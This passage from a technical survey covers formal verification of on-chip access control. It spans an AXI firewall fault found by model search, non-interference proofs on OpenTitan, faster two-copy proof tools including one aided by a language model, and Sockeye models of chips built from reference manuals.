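
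### Searching the model

LeMay and Gunter wrote the interposer in Bluespec, a hardware language in which a design is a collection of conditional updates. For example, one update might make the interposer start waiting if the rules allow a request but the network is busy. The Bluespec compiler turns the updates into Verilog. Many updates can take effect in the same clock cycle, but the result is the same as if they had happened one at a time in some order, which makes the design easier to reason about.

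The analysis used Maude, a rewriting language. The user writes the system's state as an expression, along with rules for replacing one expression with another, and Maude applies the rules to find which states the system can reach. A Bluespec update fits this form well because its condition describes the state before the change and its effect gives the state afterwards.

The researchers translated substantial parts of the Bluespec source into Maude by hand, by a method they thought a program could carry out. The main difficulty was the order of updates, because the Bluespec compiler schedules them but Maude has no built-in order for its rules. The researchers took the order from the compiler's output, imposed it on the Maude rules and let each rule apply at most once per clock cycle. Without these constraints, the search could have reported faults that the real circuit could never have.

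Next they stated the invariant that each interposer forwards only requests permitted by the policy inside it. They also modeled a misbehaving component, which could send a permitted request, a forbidden one or nothing in each clock cycle. It could also change a request before the network had accepted it, which AXI does not allow.

Maude then ran a breadth-first search, which examines everything that can happen in one step before moving on to two steps, and so on. With three choices per cycle, the component has nine possible sequences of behaviour after two cycles and 59,049 after ten. Nobody had to think of an attack in advance, because the search built these sequences from a description of what the component could do in a single cycle.

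### The fault and the fix

In a standard AXI transfer, the sender signals that its information is valid and the receiver signals that it is ready. The transfer happens when both signals are on at the same clock tick. Until then, the sender "must keep its information stable", according to Arm.

A straightforward interposer relies on this promise. It checks and approves a request, waits if the network is busy, and then forwards whatever the component is sending when the network is ready. A component that broke the protocol by changing its request during the wait could therefore get one request approved and another forwarded. In the example above, the interposer might approve a read of address 70 and then forward a read of an address outside the region. Software can have the same kind of fault, for instance when someone swaps a file after a program has checked it but before the program opens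 it.

The fix was to store the request that the interposer checks and forward exactly that one, regardless of what the component does in the meantime. The part of the corrected interposer that handles requests has three states:

- **Idle.** It can accept a new request. If the policy allows the request and the network is ready, the request goes straight through.
- **Waiting.** It has approved and stored a request, and is waiting for the network to accept it.
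- **Committed.** It has stored a request that no current rule allows, and is waiting for a decision from the integrity core.

The storage takes up space on the chip, and LeMay and Gunter say a designer could not reasonably be expected to include it in a straightforward version from the start. The figures in the table include this storage.

Tests with components that follow the protocol would never have triggered this fault. A formal proof could have missed it too, because engineers often tell the proof tool to assume that the surrounding components follow the protocol. That assumption removes the counterexample, as it did for the one-bit gate. But here it would cover the suspect component, and the firewall is supposed to work even if that component breaks the protocol. An outside party who receives a proof about access control should therefore ask which protocol rules the proof assumes and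 which components are assumed to follow them.

### What remained unproved

LeMay and Gunter say they had not formally verified the firewall. They describe the search as an initial analysis and call for a full verification later. They measured the overhead of the corrected interposer but report no proof that it satisfies the invariant.

The search also covered only part of the possible behaviour. The model left out parts of the firewall, and the misbehaving component chose from three actions each cycle, whereas a real one controls many wires, including 32-bit addresses and data. LeMay and Gunter wanted to extend the model to every sequence of values a component could send. To keep the search manageable, they suggested using induction to show that a model with narrower addresses behaves like the full design in the relevant ways.

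A malicious component might also change its signals in the middle of a clock cycle, which a model that advances one cycle at a time cannot represent. The remedy is a row of registers at the port, which holds the component's signals fixed for the whole cycle and adds a one-cycle delay.

Even a complete proof of the invariant would not reassure a cloud company worried about losing lawful work, because an interposer that never forwarded anything would satisfy it. The invariant also takes the policy inside the interposer as given, so if the integrity core's firmware loads the wrong rule, the interposer will enforce that rule. The firmware is short enough for a person to read, but the reader would also need to know that the chip is running that version. LeMay and Gunter suggest attestation for this.

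Someone must also confirm that every route to the protected addresses passes through an interposer. In one commercial Arm processor that LeMay and Gunter discuss, up to four cores share a cache, a small fast memory between them and the main memory. The interposers would have to go between the cores and this cache, and the firewall would then depend on the cache's controller to handle addresses correctly. Much of the design is specific to AXI, so an accelerator using another protocol would need a re-engineered firewall and a new analysis.

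The security claim also depends on components outside the model. LeMay and Gunter trusted the compiler to produce Verilog that matched their Bluespec, and the network fabric and memory controller to handle approved requests correctly. They also had to trust some connecting Verilog code, which they thought was simple enough to check by hand.

### Later work on the compiler and the network

Trusting the network fabric is a substantial assumption. *XRAY* (Zonta, Hinderling and Shinde) tested seven AXI interconnects, including commercial ones, and found 41 violations of expected behaviour, 22 of which existing checking tools had missed.

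*NoC-Out* (Kurze, Farka and Ertel, 2026) addresses both the compiler and the fabric. It uses Kôika, a rule-based hardware language that is similar to Bluespec and is built into the proof-checking program Rocq. Kôika's compiler comes with a proof that its Verilog output behaves as the source code specifies. An engineer who wrote a firewall in Kôika would therefore not have to trust the compiler the way LeMay and Gunter did, but would still have to trust the software that turns the Verilog into gates.

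The new tool, NoC-Out, generates the network itself. The user chooses the number of dimensions and their sizes, and the tool produces a grid whose edges wrap around. Kurze and colleagues proved once, for every network the tool can generate, that any message that enters will eventually reach its destination. Checking each network separately would be much harder, because even a two-by-two network that carries one bit of data at a time has, by their estimate, 2³⁶ states, or about 69 billion.

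This proof complements an access-control proof. It shows that the network delivers every message, including one that the sender had no right to send. The firewall's invariant covers which requests may enter the network, not whether the network delivers them. The current version of NoC-Out also simplifies the network by allowing each link between two routers to hold only one message at a time.

Companies also sell hardware that guards against protocol violations while a chip is running. AMD's *SI-Side Mode Protocol Violation Faults* (2025) describes a firewall that monitors AXI traffic on an FPGA and stops transfers that break any of a list of rules, such as the rule that a sender must not withdraw a request before the receiver has accepted it. AMD's *Applications* (2025) includes accelerators among the firewall's intended uses. A customer may load an accelerator design "of questionable reliability"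 onto an FPGA, where it sends requests to another computer's memory, and the firewall keeps the design's errors from corrupting that system.

The rules AMD lists concern the form of a transfer, whereas LeMay and Gunter's policy concerns which addresses a component may reach. The two kinds of check can support each other. One of the rules forbids a burst to cross a 4-kilobyte boundary, and in LeMay and Gunter's scheme every region of 4 kilobytes or more begins and ends on such a boundary. If something enforces that rule, a burst that starts inside one of these regions cannot run past its end, so the policy's author does not have to account for that case.

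### Malformed packets at Intel

Intel now uses formal verification to ask a similar question about its own designs. *Hardening Security of Hardware IPs by Verifying Negative Space Formally* (Ray, 2025) describes the work of INT31, a security research team at the company. The "negative space" of a design is the set of inputs its designers did not expect. The team concentrates on malformed packets, which are messages between components that break at least one rule of the protocol.

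Software companies look for this sort of fault by fuzzing, feeding a program large amounts of strange input and watching for crashes. Ray argues that fuzzing is much less effective for hardware, because a circuit that receives a bad packet may enter the wrong state and show no sign of it for many clock cycles. Only a checker that compares the circuit's behavior with its intended behavior will detect the error.

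One of his examples is a filter that expects an opening packet, then a packet with a security tag, then the body of the message. An attacker could leave out the tag or the opening packet, or send the packets in a different order. Engineers who rely on simulation have to write a separate test for each possibility. With formal verification, they can describe all the illegal sequences in a single property, and if the filter handles one of them wrongly, the tool can produce that sequence as a counterexample.

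Intel's method adapts a compliance monitor that its engineers already had for ordinary verification. The monitor surrounds a design with a formal description of the protocol, which includes assumptions that keep the inputs within the protocol and checks that the outputs follow it. To explore malformed packets, the engineers switch off some of the input assumptions and add output checks, reusing most of the existing work.

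How many assumptions engineers should remove depends on whom they distrust. If inputs arrive from untrusted external pins, Ray says that engineers should assume nothing about them. If an attacker controls only the data inside a packet, engineers can still assume that the signal exchange around it is correct. The fault LeMay and Gunter reported was in that exchange, so an analysis based on that assumption would have missed it.

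Ray also distinguishes designs that receive packets from designs that send them. For a receiver, simulation can find some early bugs, because engineers can send it particular bad packets and watch what happens. For a sender, the aim is to show that it never produces a malformed packet, and he thinks only formal verification may be able to show this exhaustively. A firewall does both, receiving requests from a suspect component and sending the approved ones into the network.

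The bugs the team found in receivers were fairly mundane. Some designs lacked the logic to detect an error, and others detected the error but did not report it or failed to drop the bad packet. In some cases the error-handling logic ended up in the wrong state or did not match the specification. An access-control circuit could have any of these faults and still pass every test that uses only valid requests.

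On whole IP blocks, the compliance monitors sometimes gave results for only a limited number of cycles. For one block, the engineers therefore checked a much smaller submodule against six security requirements for malformed packets. Writing the formal properties took about a month and a half, and checking them exposed several bugs in the RTL and the firmware. After the engineers fixed these bugs, the tool proved in 12 minutes that the submodule met the requirements.

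Ray reports complete proofs of many properties on many IP blocks, far more than LeMay and Gunter proved with one search of a partial model. But he does not name the blocks, publish the properties or say how many bugs the team found. LeMay and Gunter published their invariant, attacker model and counterexample, so an outsider can at least judge whether they checked the right property against the right attacker.

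## Proving access control correct when the design source is available

LeMay and Gunter's search found one fault in their firewall, and they fixed it. That doesn't show that no similar fault remains, which anyone relying on such a firewall needs to know. Researchers with access to the RTL have tried to show this in two ways. One is to check the design against each known kind of access control fault, and the other is to prove a single general statement that would be false if the design had any such fault.

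### Checking against a catalogue

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a numbered list of common weaknesses in software and hardware. Each entry describes a kind of mistake, such as failing to set a security register to a safe value on reset. *Aker* (Restuccia, Meza and Kastner, 2021) presents an access-control system and uses this list to check it.

AKER puts a small circuit called a wrapper between the network and a component that sends requests, the same place LeMay and Gunter put their interposer. A trusted processor sets each wrapper's policy over a separate connection, and the wrapper blocks all requests until its policy is set. A request must lie entirely within a permitted region, which should also stop a burst from running past the region's end. After a single illegal request, the wrapper cuts its component off from the network until the trusted processor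 readmits it.

The researchers picked 17 catalogue entries that apply to the wrapper itself, seven that concern its communication with the trusted processor, and three that arise when several components share the chip. They turned these into requirements in English and then into property templates, and a program filled in the signal names. One requirement is that a component cannot exchange data with a memory while its wrapper is resetting. The matching template tags whatever the component sends during the reset and fails if any tagged information reaches the memory. *A Framework for Design, Verification, and Management of SoC Access Control Systems*, an expanded version of the work by Restuccia, Meza and colleagues, reports about 1,800 such properties.

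Restuccia and colleagues checked these properties by simulation. A test program steps the wrapper through resets and configurations, and a commercial tool counts how often each property fails, so a clean result covers only the sequences that the tests ran. Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues (2023), in *Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees*, object instead that properties drawn from a catalogue cover only known weaknesses, which would still be true if somebody proved all 1,800. Restuccia and colleagues acknowledge that hardware entries are a fairly recent addition to the catalogue and that a designer may spot a weakness with no entry, so they added some requirements from their own analysis. An outside party can still use the catalogue in an audit, by asking why the designers left an entry out.

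AKER also looks for mistakes in the policy. Suppose one component may read a protected memory and write to a shared buffer, while another may read only the buffer. Neither breaks a rule, but the first can copy protected data into the buffer, where the second can read it. AKER's software searches a policy for such combinations. It also finds leaks that occur when old data stays in the buffer after the chip switches from one set of permissions to another.

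One of the AKER experiments shows why blocking forbidden requests may not be enough. One component flooded the network with illegal requests while another made ordinary ones. When a protection unit at the memory checked the requests, a short legitimate transfer took 38.72 microseconds instead of 1.22, because the illegal requests still used up time on the network. With AKER's wrappers, which stop illegal requests before they enter the network, the transfer still took 1.22 microseconds. A property that only requires forbidden requests to be blocked would hold for both systems.

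### Two copies of the same chip

Mehmedagić and colleagues start from a more general condition called non-interference, which requires that nothing an untrusted component does affects the trusted part of the chip. The method for proving it, UPEC-OI, does not need a list of attacks.

Non-interference is a property of pairs of runs, because "makes a difference" means a difference from what would have happened otherwise. Proof tools normally examine one run at a time, so the standard solution is to build a model containing two copies of the chip and have the tool search for a pair of runs in which the trusted parts diverge.

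In the small chip from earlier, processors A and B share a memory and a gate controls B's requests. Suppose B is untrusted and the gate is meant to block its writes. The two copies start in the same state, but in one B tries to write 5 to a memory cell and in the other B does nothing. If the gate works, the cell holds the same value in both copies afterwards. If the gate has a fault, the cell may hold 5 in one copy and its old value in the other, and the tool reports this pair of runs as a counterexample. The tool checks every possible pair of behaviours for B, so nobody has to think of the fault in advance. It would also report a fault that only made A wait one cycle longer, because A would then be at different points in its program in the two copies.

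Stated formally, the condition applies to any two runs τ₁ and τ₂ in which the chip has an allowed configuration, and to any time *t*:

> If state(τ₁) = state(τ₂) at time *t*, and in(τ₁) = in(τ₂) from *t* onwards, then out(τ₁) = out(τ₂) from *t* onwards.

"State" means the contents of the trusted part's registers, "in" means everything that enters the chip from outside, and "out" means what the trusted part sends out of the chip. The condition does not mention the untrusted part's state, so that state may differ between the runs. Since everything else is equal, only that state could make the outputs differ.

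Mehmedagić and colleagues assume an allowed configuration throughout in only one of the two copies. The other copy starts with the same settings, but they are free to change, so if the untrusted component can tamper with them, the copies diverge and the tool reports it. If the assumption applied to both copies, the tool would miss any fault that let the untrusted component change the settings.

UPEC-OI grew out of research on whether processors leak secrets. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) used two copies of a processor that differed only in a secret, and checked whether the difference could spread to anything an attacker's program could observe. UPEC-OI checks the opposite direction, using copies that differ in the untrusted component and testing whether the difference can spread to the trusted part.

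### From a few cycles to any length of time

A solver can follow two copies of a whole chip for only a few cycles before the problem becomes too large. UPEC-OI's result still covers runs of any length, because it starts from an arbitrary state instead of a reset. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023), which applies the two-copy method to a whole microcontroller, explains that such a starting state represents every possible history of inputs. In the earlier example of the gate with a forgotten timer, a 100-cycle search from a reset ended before the timer reached 1,000. A search from an arbitrary state covers this case immediately, because one of the possible starting states has the timer at 1,000. However, the solver may also start from states that the chip can never reach, which the engineer then has to exclude with invariants.

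UPEC-OI keeps track of how far a difference can spread. If it reaches the trusted part's outputs or a register that trusted software uses directly, the tool raises a "trespass alert" and someone has to investigate. Other trusted registers are purely internal, such as one that records whose turn it is to use a shared connection. Untrusted traffic may change these without doing any harm, so a difference there only raises a "propagation alert", which tells the tool where to look next. The procedure is roughly as follows:

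1. Let the untrusted component's signals differ for one cycle, and list the internal registers that can differ as a result.
2. Lengthen the search by one cycle at a time, starting from the registers found so far, until a longer search adds nothing to the list.
3. Start from an arbitrary state in which only registers on the list may differ, and check that this is still true one cycle later. If another register can differ, add it to the list and check again.

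If the procedure ends without a trespass alert, it has shown that the copies never differ in any trusted register outside the list. This invariant holds at the start and every step preserves it, so by induction it holds however long the chip runs. The list contains no outputs and nothing that trusted software uses directly, so the untrusted component cannot affect either.

### Components without source code

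Companies that assemble chips often cannot see inside the IP blocks they buy. UPEC-OI handles an untrusted block by removing its internals from the model and letting its outputs take any values. The proof then holds whatever the supplier put inside, even if the block ignores the network's protocol. It covers every sequence of values the block could send, as LeMay and Gunter had hoped to do, but it still cannot represent signals that change mid-cycle. The solver may also report attacks that the actual block could never carry out, and engineers may spend time defending against them.

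Mehmedagić and colleagues can also remove most of the trusted components, but for a different reason. Two identical components that start in the same state and receive the same inputs produce the same outputs. The solver can therefore assume that a trusted component's outputs match in the two copies as long as its inputs match, so it needs to check only the inputs. If a difference reaches the inputs, the engineer restores the component's internals and repeats the check.

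This reduces how much source code the proof needs, but whoever runs it must still have the RTL of the network, the access-control logic and any trusted component that a difference can reach.

### The OpenTitan case

OpenTitan is an open-source project that develops a root of trust, a small chip that carries out security-critical operations for a larger system. Its Earl Grey chip has one main processor core, called Ibex, and a few dozen other components, including memories and encryption units. Two crossbars, switches that route requests, connect these components. The project develops and trusts all of them, so the chip had no adjustable access control between them.

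Mehmedagić and colleagues imagined a company that builds on Earl Grey by adding IP blocks from other suppliers. They gave every component a one-bit security level, let only the Ibex core change these bits, and modified the crossbars to reject requests from untrusted components to trusted ones. They then attached two stand-ins for the suppliers' blocks, one that sends requests and one that answers them. Before starting on security, they verified that the modified chip functioned correctly.

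UPEC-OI found eight weaknesses, some in the new access-control logic and some in the existing hardware. The paper describes three. In one, untrusted traffic could delay a trusted operation on a shared connection. In another, an untrusted component could hold up a transfer indefinitely. In the third, the routing logic in OpenTitan's original source code could mishandle an unexpected message and leave the chip unable to communicate until a reset. The researchers confirmed this third flaw in simulation and reported it to OpenTitan's developers, who acknowledged it as a security risk.

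All three weaknesses involve delay or blockage. Checking LeMay and Gunter's invariant, that only permitted requests get through, would not have revealed them, because it does not cover how long requests take. A cloud company that fears interruptions to lawful work might care about these weaknesses even more than a regulator would.

The repairs were fairly small. The researchers gave trusted traffic its own path between the crossbars, added a buffer with a limit on pending requests, and proposed one more condition in the routing logic. UPEC-OI also showed that their first idea for fixing the delay, giving trusted requests priority, would not have been enough. They went through 19 rounds of checking and repair over about three person-months, including the time spent writing the access-control logic and testing its ordinary functions.

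The final proof had four parts, one for each group of signals from the two untrusted components. It ran on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Signals that may differ between the copies | Computing time | Peak memory | Longest search from the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from the component that sends them | 6 h 41 min | 23.9 GB | 12 cycles |
| The same component's signal that it is ready for an answer | 11 h 14 min | 25.5 GB | 13 cycles |
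| Answers from the component that receives requests | 26 s | 7.0 GB | 3 cycles |
| The same component's signal that it is ready for a request | 3 s | 6.1 GB | 1 cycle |

Most of this time went to checks that found no faults. When there was one, the solver returned a counterexample in under five minutes.

Mehmedagić and colleagues emphasise that the chip has almost 14 million bits of state, and that theirs is the first such guarantee for a chip of realistic size. However, the solver never had to reason about most of those bits, because they belonged to components that the researchers had removed from the model. The case shows that a chip's total size need not matter if its access control is compact and few trusted components are exposed to the untrusted ones.

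### What the proof takes for granted

The result covers integrity, meaning that the untrusted part cannot affect the trusted part, but not secrecy. A usage restriction may need both, since nobody should be able to alter the record of a chip's use or read the key the chip uses to prove its identity.

Related methods do address secrecy. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* looks for leaks through timing, and *VeriCHERI* (2024) covers both secrecy and integrity in a processor that attaches access limits to the memory addresses its programs use. Secrecy is harder to specify than integrity. Any write to protected data breaches integrity, but a processor may safely fetch protected data while it is still checking permission, as long as it discards the data if the check fails. A property that forbade every such fetch would rule out a safe design, so VeriCHERI checks whether the data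 can reach anything the attacker can observe.

UPEC-OI also relies on a trusted controller, the only component allowed to change the access-control settings. The proof doesn't cover the controller's firmware, which has to choose the right settings. The engineer supplies the set of allowed configurations, and the proof applies only while one of them is in force and the controller leaves it unchanged. The OpenTitan case had only one allowed configuration, in which the two added components were untrusted and everything else was trusted. Mehmedagić and colleagues expect few allowed configurations in practice because a chip's architecture usually determines where the trust boundaries lie.

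The engineers may add further assumptions during the proof. Some counterexamples depend on software misconfiguring the processor's memory protection, a trusted component behaving incorrectly, or unusual external inputs such as a debugging request. The engineers can change the hardware to handle these cases or exclude them. Each exclusion becomes a formal condition that the software, component or user must meet, and the finished proof comes with a list of these conditions.

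UPEC-OI treats everything outside the chip as trustworthy. This is sensible for a company that buys IP blocks and trusts its own customers, but it fits a usage restriction badly, because the regulator is worried about the owner, who controls much of the software and everything connected to the chip. A proof that assumes the owner sends no debugging requests would be of little use to the regulator. An outside party should therefore read a proof's conditions before giving it any weight.

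Strict non-interference may also be the wrong property for some restrictions. A meter has to respond to the accelerator whose use it measures, and a licence usually arrives through the owner's computer. In both cases, something untrusted legitimately influences something trusted. The paper describes a weaker version that covers differences in data but not in timing, but this would not solve the problem, because the meter's reading is itself data. Someone would have to specify exactly which influences are legitimate, and no known public work has done this for a usage restriction.

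A two-copy proof also leaves the foreign buyer's worry unresolved, because it compares the trusted part with itself and so provides little evidence that the part behaves as advertised. If the maker had hidden an off-switch in the trusted controller, the same outside signal would switch off both copies at once, and the solver would find no difference.

### Faster and more automatic proofs

In 2026, several groups tried to make two-copy proofs require less computation and less expert help. *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) modified IC3, a widely used algorithm that builds an invariant piece by piece. IC3 finds a bad state and shows that the design cannot reach it. It then extends the argument to as many similar states as possible and records the result. It repeats these steps until the recorded facts are strong enough for a proof by induction.

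A standard IC3 tool doesn't make use of the model containing the same design twice, so it may prove something about one copy and then repeat much the same work for the other. To prove that two 64-bit registers always match, it has to rule out at least 128 kinds of mismatch, two for every bit. SecIC3 records each fact for both copies at once. For every pair of registers, it also adds a signal that shows whether they differ, so the tool can rule out all the mismatches in one step.

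Tan and colleagues tested this on ten open-source designs, checking whether the time a computation takes can reveal the data. SecIC3 found proofs for eight of them, 2 to 49.3 times as fast as the best standard tool. For the other two, a floating-point multiplier and a divider, it found no proof within the one-hour limit and showed only that the property held for the first 15 and 103 cycles respectively.

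Later in the year, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed in *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification* that two registers often need to match only some of the time. For example, a register may hold leftover data between calculations, when a mismatch is harmless. Their tool proposes statements of the form "these registers match whenever the circuit is in this phase" and keeps only those it can prove. This gave a proof for the divider in as little as 34 seconds, but the multiplier still ran out of time after half an hour in every mode. The extra work can also make a proof slower. With one of the two solvers they tried, the proof for a processor core went from a few seconds to more than two minutes.

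In *SLED-IFV*, the same researchers (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 read the design and propose a way to split up the proof. The model can suggest replacing a complicated block with a simpler stand-in that is free to do anything consistent with a stated rule. The solver must then prove that the real block obeys the rule and that the security property holds with the stand-in. The model can also suggest that certain control registers always match in the two copies, which the solver must prove along with the main property. Some designs need both a stand-in and matching registers.

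Across nine cases built from real designs, the largest speed-up was 603-fold, from about 20 minutes to 2 seconds. Two proofs that had not finished in 12 hours took under a minute each. One of them showed that when the Ibex core, the main processor in OpenTitan, runs a fixed program, its pattern of memory accesses does not depend on the data. These times exclude the language model, which took about 25 seconds per attempt and usually needed one to four attempts.

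Language models can get this wrong. In a separate test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right kind of split for all nine cases on the first attempt but applied it in the wrong place in three. It corrected these after receiving the solver's output. A wrong suggestion wastes time but does not produce a false proof, because acceptance depends only on the solver. A proof can still be empty if an error in the set-up makes almost any statement provable. The system therefore also gives the solver a deliberately false rule and a version of the design with a deliberate leak, and accepts the proof only if the solver rejects the rule and detects the leak.

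This arrangement suits an outside party, who would not have to trust the language model or even know that an engineer had used one. But people still choose what to protect, what an attacker can observe and what to assume. The language model will speed up the proof even if they choose the wrong property.

Kurze and colleagues avoid the growth in verification effort for on-chip networks, because their proof covers every network that their generator can produce and a larger network needs no new proof. In recent work that they cite, checking a weaker property on a single network took hours to days. Their proof assumes that every component accepts an arriving message immediately. In the OpenTitan case, nothing forced an untrusted component to do this, so it could hold up a transfer. A designer who used such a network with untrusted components would therefore need extra circuitry to make the assumption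 true, much like the buffer in the OpenTitan repair.

### How far this is from an AI accelerator

Researchers disagree about how large a design these methods can handle. Mehmedagić and colleagues consider their approach practical for chips of realistic size, while Tan and colleagues write that formal security verification has so far been limited to small systems. Much of the disagreement comes from how much simplification and manual work they allow. UPEC-OI could be applied to a whole chip because its developers removed most of the components and spent months studying counterexamples, whereas SecIC3 is applied to a complete circuit with little manual work.

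Rahman, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification*, reviewed the main ways of checking a chip's security before manufacture. They consider formal verification especially effective for a well-defined property of a limited part of the chip, and give access-control rules as an example. For a whole chip, they conclude that it is "rarely sufficient by itself", because the number of states grows too quickly, simplifying the design takes a lot of work, and realistic software and surroundings are hard to model. They argue for emulation, in which engineers run the design on special hardware fast enough to start an operating system. Emulation can expose problems that involve firmware and long periods of use, but as a form of testing it cannot show that no fault remains. The OpenTitan result fits this assessment quite well, since it is a strong proof about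 the access control but does not cover the firmware.

The largest circuit in the SecIC3 tests has about 600,000 gates in each copy, or about 2.4 million transistors at a rough four per gate. An H100 has more than 30,000 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because much of an accelerator consists of repeated arithmetic units, and a proof about access control could leave most of them out. Still, these tools cannot yet handle a single floating-point multiplier, which is a little discouraging because accelerators are mostly made of multipliers.

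The difference in kind may matter more. Earl Grey has one main processor and two crossbars. A data-centre accelerator has many units that compete for the same memory, several control processors with their own firmware, and fast links to other chips. Mehmedagić and colleagues expect UPEC-OI to work on other kinds of on-chip network, but tested it only on crossbars. In an accelerator, a small delay in one place could affect the timing of many components. The strict version of the property would then probably produce alerts across the chip, and engineers would have to restore the internals of one component after another. The version that ignores timing might be more manageable, but it would miss delays and blockages like those in the OpenTitan case.

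Public results on accelerators are scarce, and no known public work proves the access control of a complete AI accelerator correct, whether the design is open or commercial. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) includes a case study of NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator, but examines only the module through which configuration requests enter, a natural place to look for access-control faults. The paper's survey lists models suited to accelerators and reliable ways of judging the results among the unsolved problems. *VeriSegue* (2026) covers more of an accelerator. It tests Gemmini, an open design built around a 16-by-16 grid of arithmetic units, and tracks how many of about 219,000 points in the design the tests exercise. This measures how thorough the testing is but doesn't prove anything about the cases the tests miss.

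Verification is more likely to succeed for the small, separate components that Petrie and his co-authors propose. One of Petrie's security blocks would be smaller than the processor cores in these tests. A guarantee processor would be much larger, especially if it had to repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations, but the part that controls access to its settings could resemble OpenTitan. The guarantee processor's designers could also plan for verification from the start.

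## Checking the configuration of a closed chip

The OpenTitan proof applies only while the chip stays in an allowed configuration. To establish that a particular chip is in one, a checker needs an exact description of what each control register does and some evidence of what that chip's registers contain. An outside party usually has to get the description from the maker's reference manual and the evidence from the chip itself.

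### Correct logic with the wrong settings

If firmware opens a region twice as large as it should be, even correct access-control logic will let requests into the extra half. The chip may also run for a while after start-up before any rule is in place. LeMay and Gunter's interposers block everything until then, but not every commercial chip does. On the OMAP 4460, an older Texas Instruments chip for phones and tablets, registers control access to one of the on-chip connections. Any component that can reach them can change them until firmware sets them up correctly.

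The right values also have to stay in place, and chips often have lock bits for this purpose. Once firmware sets a lock bit, the hardware blocks further writes to the registers it covers until the next reset. In the earlier one-bit gate example, the proof depended on processor A never unlocking the gate. If L had a lock bit, the proof would depend only on A's firmware setting the lock at start-up. A later firmware fault could not open the gate.

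Locks can also fail. MITRE's *The 2025 CWE Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) includes debug modes that override them. In a separate group based on expert opinion, MITRE adds lock bits that software can modify and sensitive registers that a lock fails to protect. A flaw of the last kind, published in May 2026, affected registers in AMD hardware and could give an attacker with administrator rights access to an internal management network, according to *CWE-1233*, a vulnerability database page on cve.yack.one. An accelerator's owner normally has administrator rights from the start, so a regulator could not assume that exploiting such a flaw requires breaking in first.

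Chip companies have to tell programmers what the registers do, or nobody could write an operating system for the chip. They can do this in a reference manual without revealing the RTL. But manuals describe the hardware mostly in prose, which can be vague or wrong and which a proof tool cannot take as input.

### From a manual to a model

Researchers at ETH Zürich built a tool called Sockeye for people who have only a chip's manual. Earlier methods for verifying whole chips, including the proofs on OpenTitan, needed the RTL. The researchers first described Sockeye in October 2025 and released accompanying software in 2026.

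Someone first has to translate the relevant parts of the manual into Sockeye's own language. Each component becomes a module with stored values and a description of how it responds to requests. The model has no wires or clock cycles, but every number in it has an exact width in bits, so the writer has to settle details that the manual may leave out, such as what happens when a component copies a 64-bit value into a 48-bit address.

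Where the manual is ambiguous or leaves something out, the writer can use the keyword `any`, which lets the model take any value at that point. For example, a manual may not explain what a component receives when the access-control logic refuses its read. With `any`, a proof has to hold for every value the refused read could return, including whatever the real chip returns. The drawback, as with the untrusted blocks in the OpenTitan proof, is that the solver may report a violation that the real chip could never produce.

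The user then adds a configuration and a security property. The simplest kind of property requires a protected area of memory to be unchanged after a few steps. This detects forbidden writes but not reads. To detect both, the user can add an imaginary monitor that sits in front of the memory and records any forbidden request. Sockeye can also compare two copies of a chip to look for leaks.

Sockeye passes all this to a solver, which searches for a sequence of steps that breaks the property. If the solver finds one, the user tries a safer configuration. If no configuration helps, either the hardware is unsafe or the manual describes it wrongly, and the user can run the sequence on a real chip to find out which.

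### The ThunderX-1 example

The ThunderX-1 is a 48-core server processor from Marvell. The researchers explain their method using a much simplified version of it. The chip uses TrustZone, a security feature of Arm processors that divides software into a "secure world" and a "non-secure world". Each request carries a bit that shows which world it came from.

The simplified chip has one processor, 16 gigabytes of memory and an access controller between them. The controller has four regions, each with a start address, an end address and a setting for which world may use it. In the example configuration, the first region reserves the bottom 16 megabytes for the secure world, the second opens the rest of the memory to the non-secure world, and the other two are unused. (A comment in the published model gives the size of the protected area as 4 megabytes, but the numbers in the code make it 16.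 The slip is harmless, but it shows why someone should check a model line by line.)

The region settings are registers with addresses, so the processor can send requests to them as it does to memory. The controller checked which world a request came from when the request was for memory, but failed to do so when it was for the controller's own registers. Non-secure software could therefore change the rules meant to confine it. Better settings would not help, because the same software could change those too. The fix is one extra condition that makes the controller accept requests for its registers only from the secure world.

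For the corrected chip, the invariant is that the processor is running non-secure software and none of the four regions lets such software reach the bottom 16 megabytes. The proof consists of three checks:

1. The invariant is true once the set-up is complete.
2. If it is true in any state, it is still true after one more request, whatever the request's type, address and data.
3. While it is true, a request cannot change anything in the bottom 16 megabytes.

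Together, these three checks show that non-secure software can never change the protected area, however many requests it sends. On the faulty chip, the second check fails. The solver handles each check automatically, but a person has to confirm that the three together imply the desired conclusion. The researchers found that this step was a small part of reviewing one another's models.

The invariant tends to be much easier to find here than in an RTL proof, because it usually just lists the settings that must not change.

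### Results on eight platforms

The researchers modeled eight platforms. They got most of the manuals from the makers' websites, but had to sign a non-disclosure agreement for the ThunderX-1.

| Platform | Lines in the model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell ThunderX-1, a server processor | 2,366 | A previously unknown vulnerability, and one proof |
| AMD Ryzen, a family of PC processors | 1,956 | Found a known vulnerability again |
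| ASPEED AST2600, a server management chip | 2,504 | The network adaptor always counts as secure, so its driver has to run in the secure world |
| Nvidia Jetson TX2, an industrial computer module | 9,667 | Some software configurations bypass TrustZone |
| Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a microcontroller board | 1,096 | An error in the manual, and two proofs |
| STMicroelectronics STM32H753, a microcontroller | 3,984 | Found a known fault in its read protection again |
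| Texas Instruments OMAP 4460, a phone and tablet chip | 1,934 | Wrong settings give a memory-copying component access it should not have |
| Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+, a processor with programmable logic | 2,319 | One proof |

The new vulnerability was the missing check in the full ThunderX-1. Marvell confirmed it and said it affects a wide family of network appliances already in use. The manual described the hardware accurately, so anyone with access to it could have found the flaw by working through the consequences of that description. This is the best evidence that a formal model can reveal something that ordinary reading misses. Owners of the affected equipment may not know about the flaw. In July 2026, Marvell's public list had four security advisories for its data processing units, the product line that includes the related OCTEON chips, and none appears to match.

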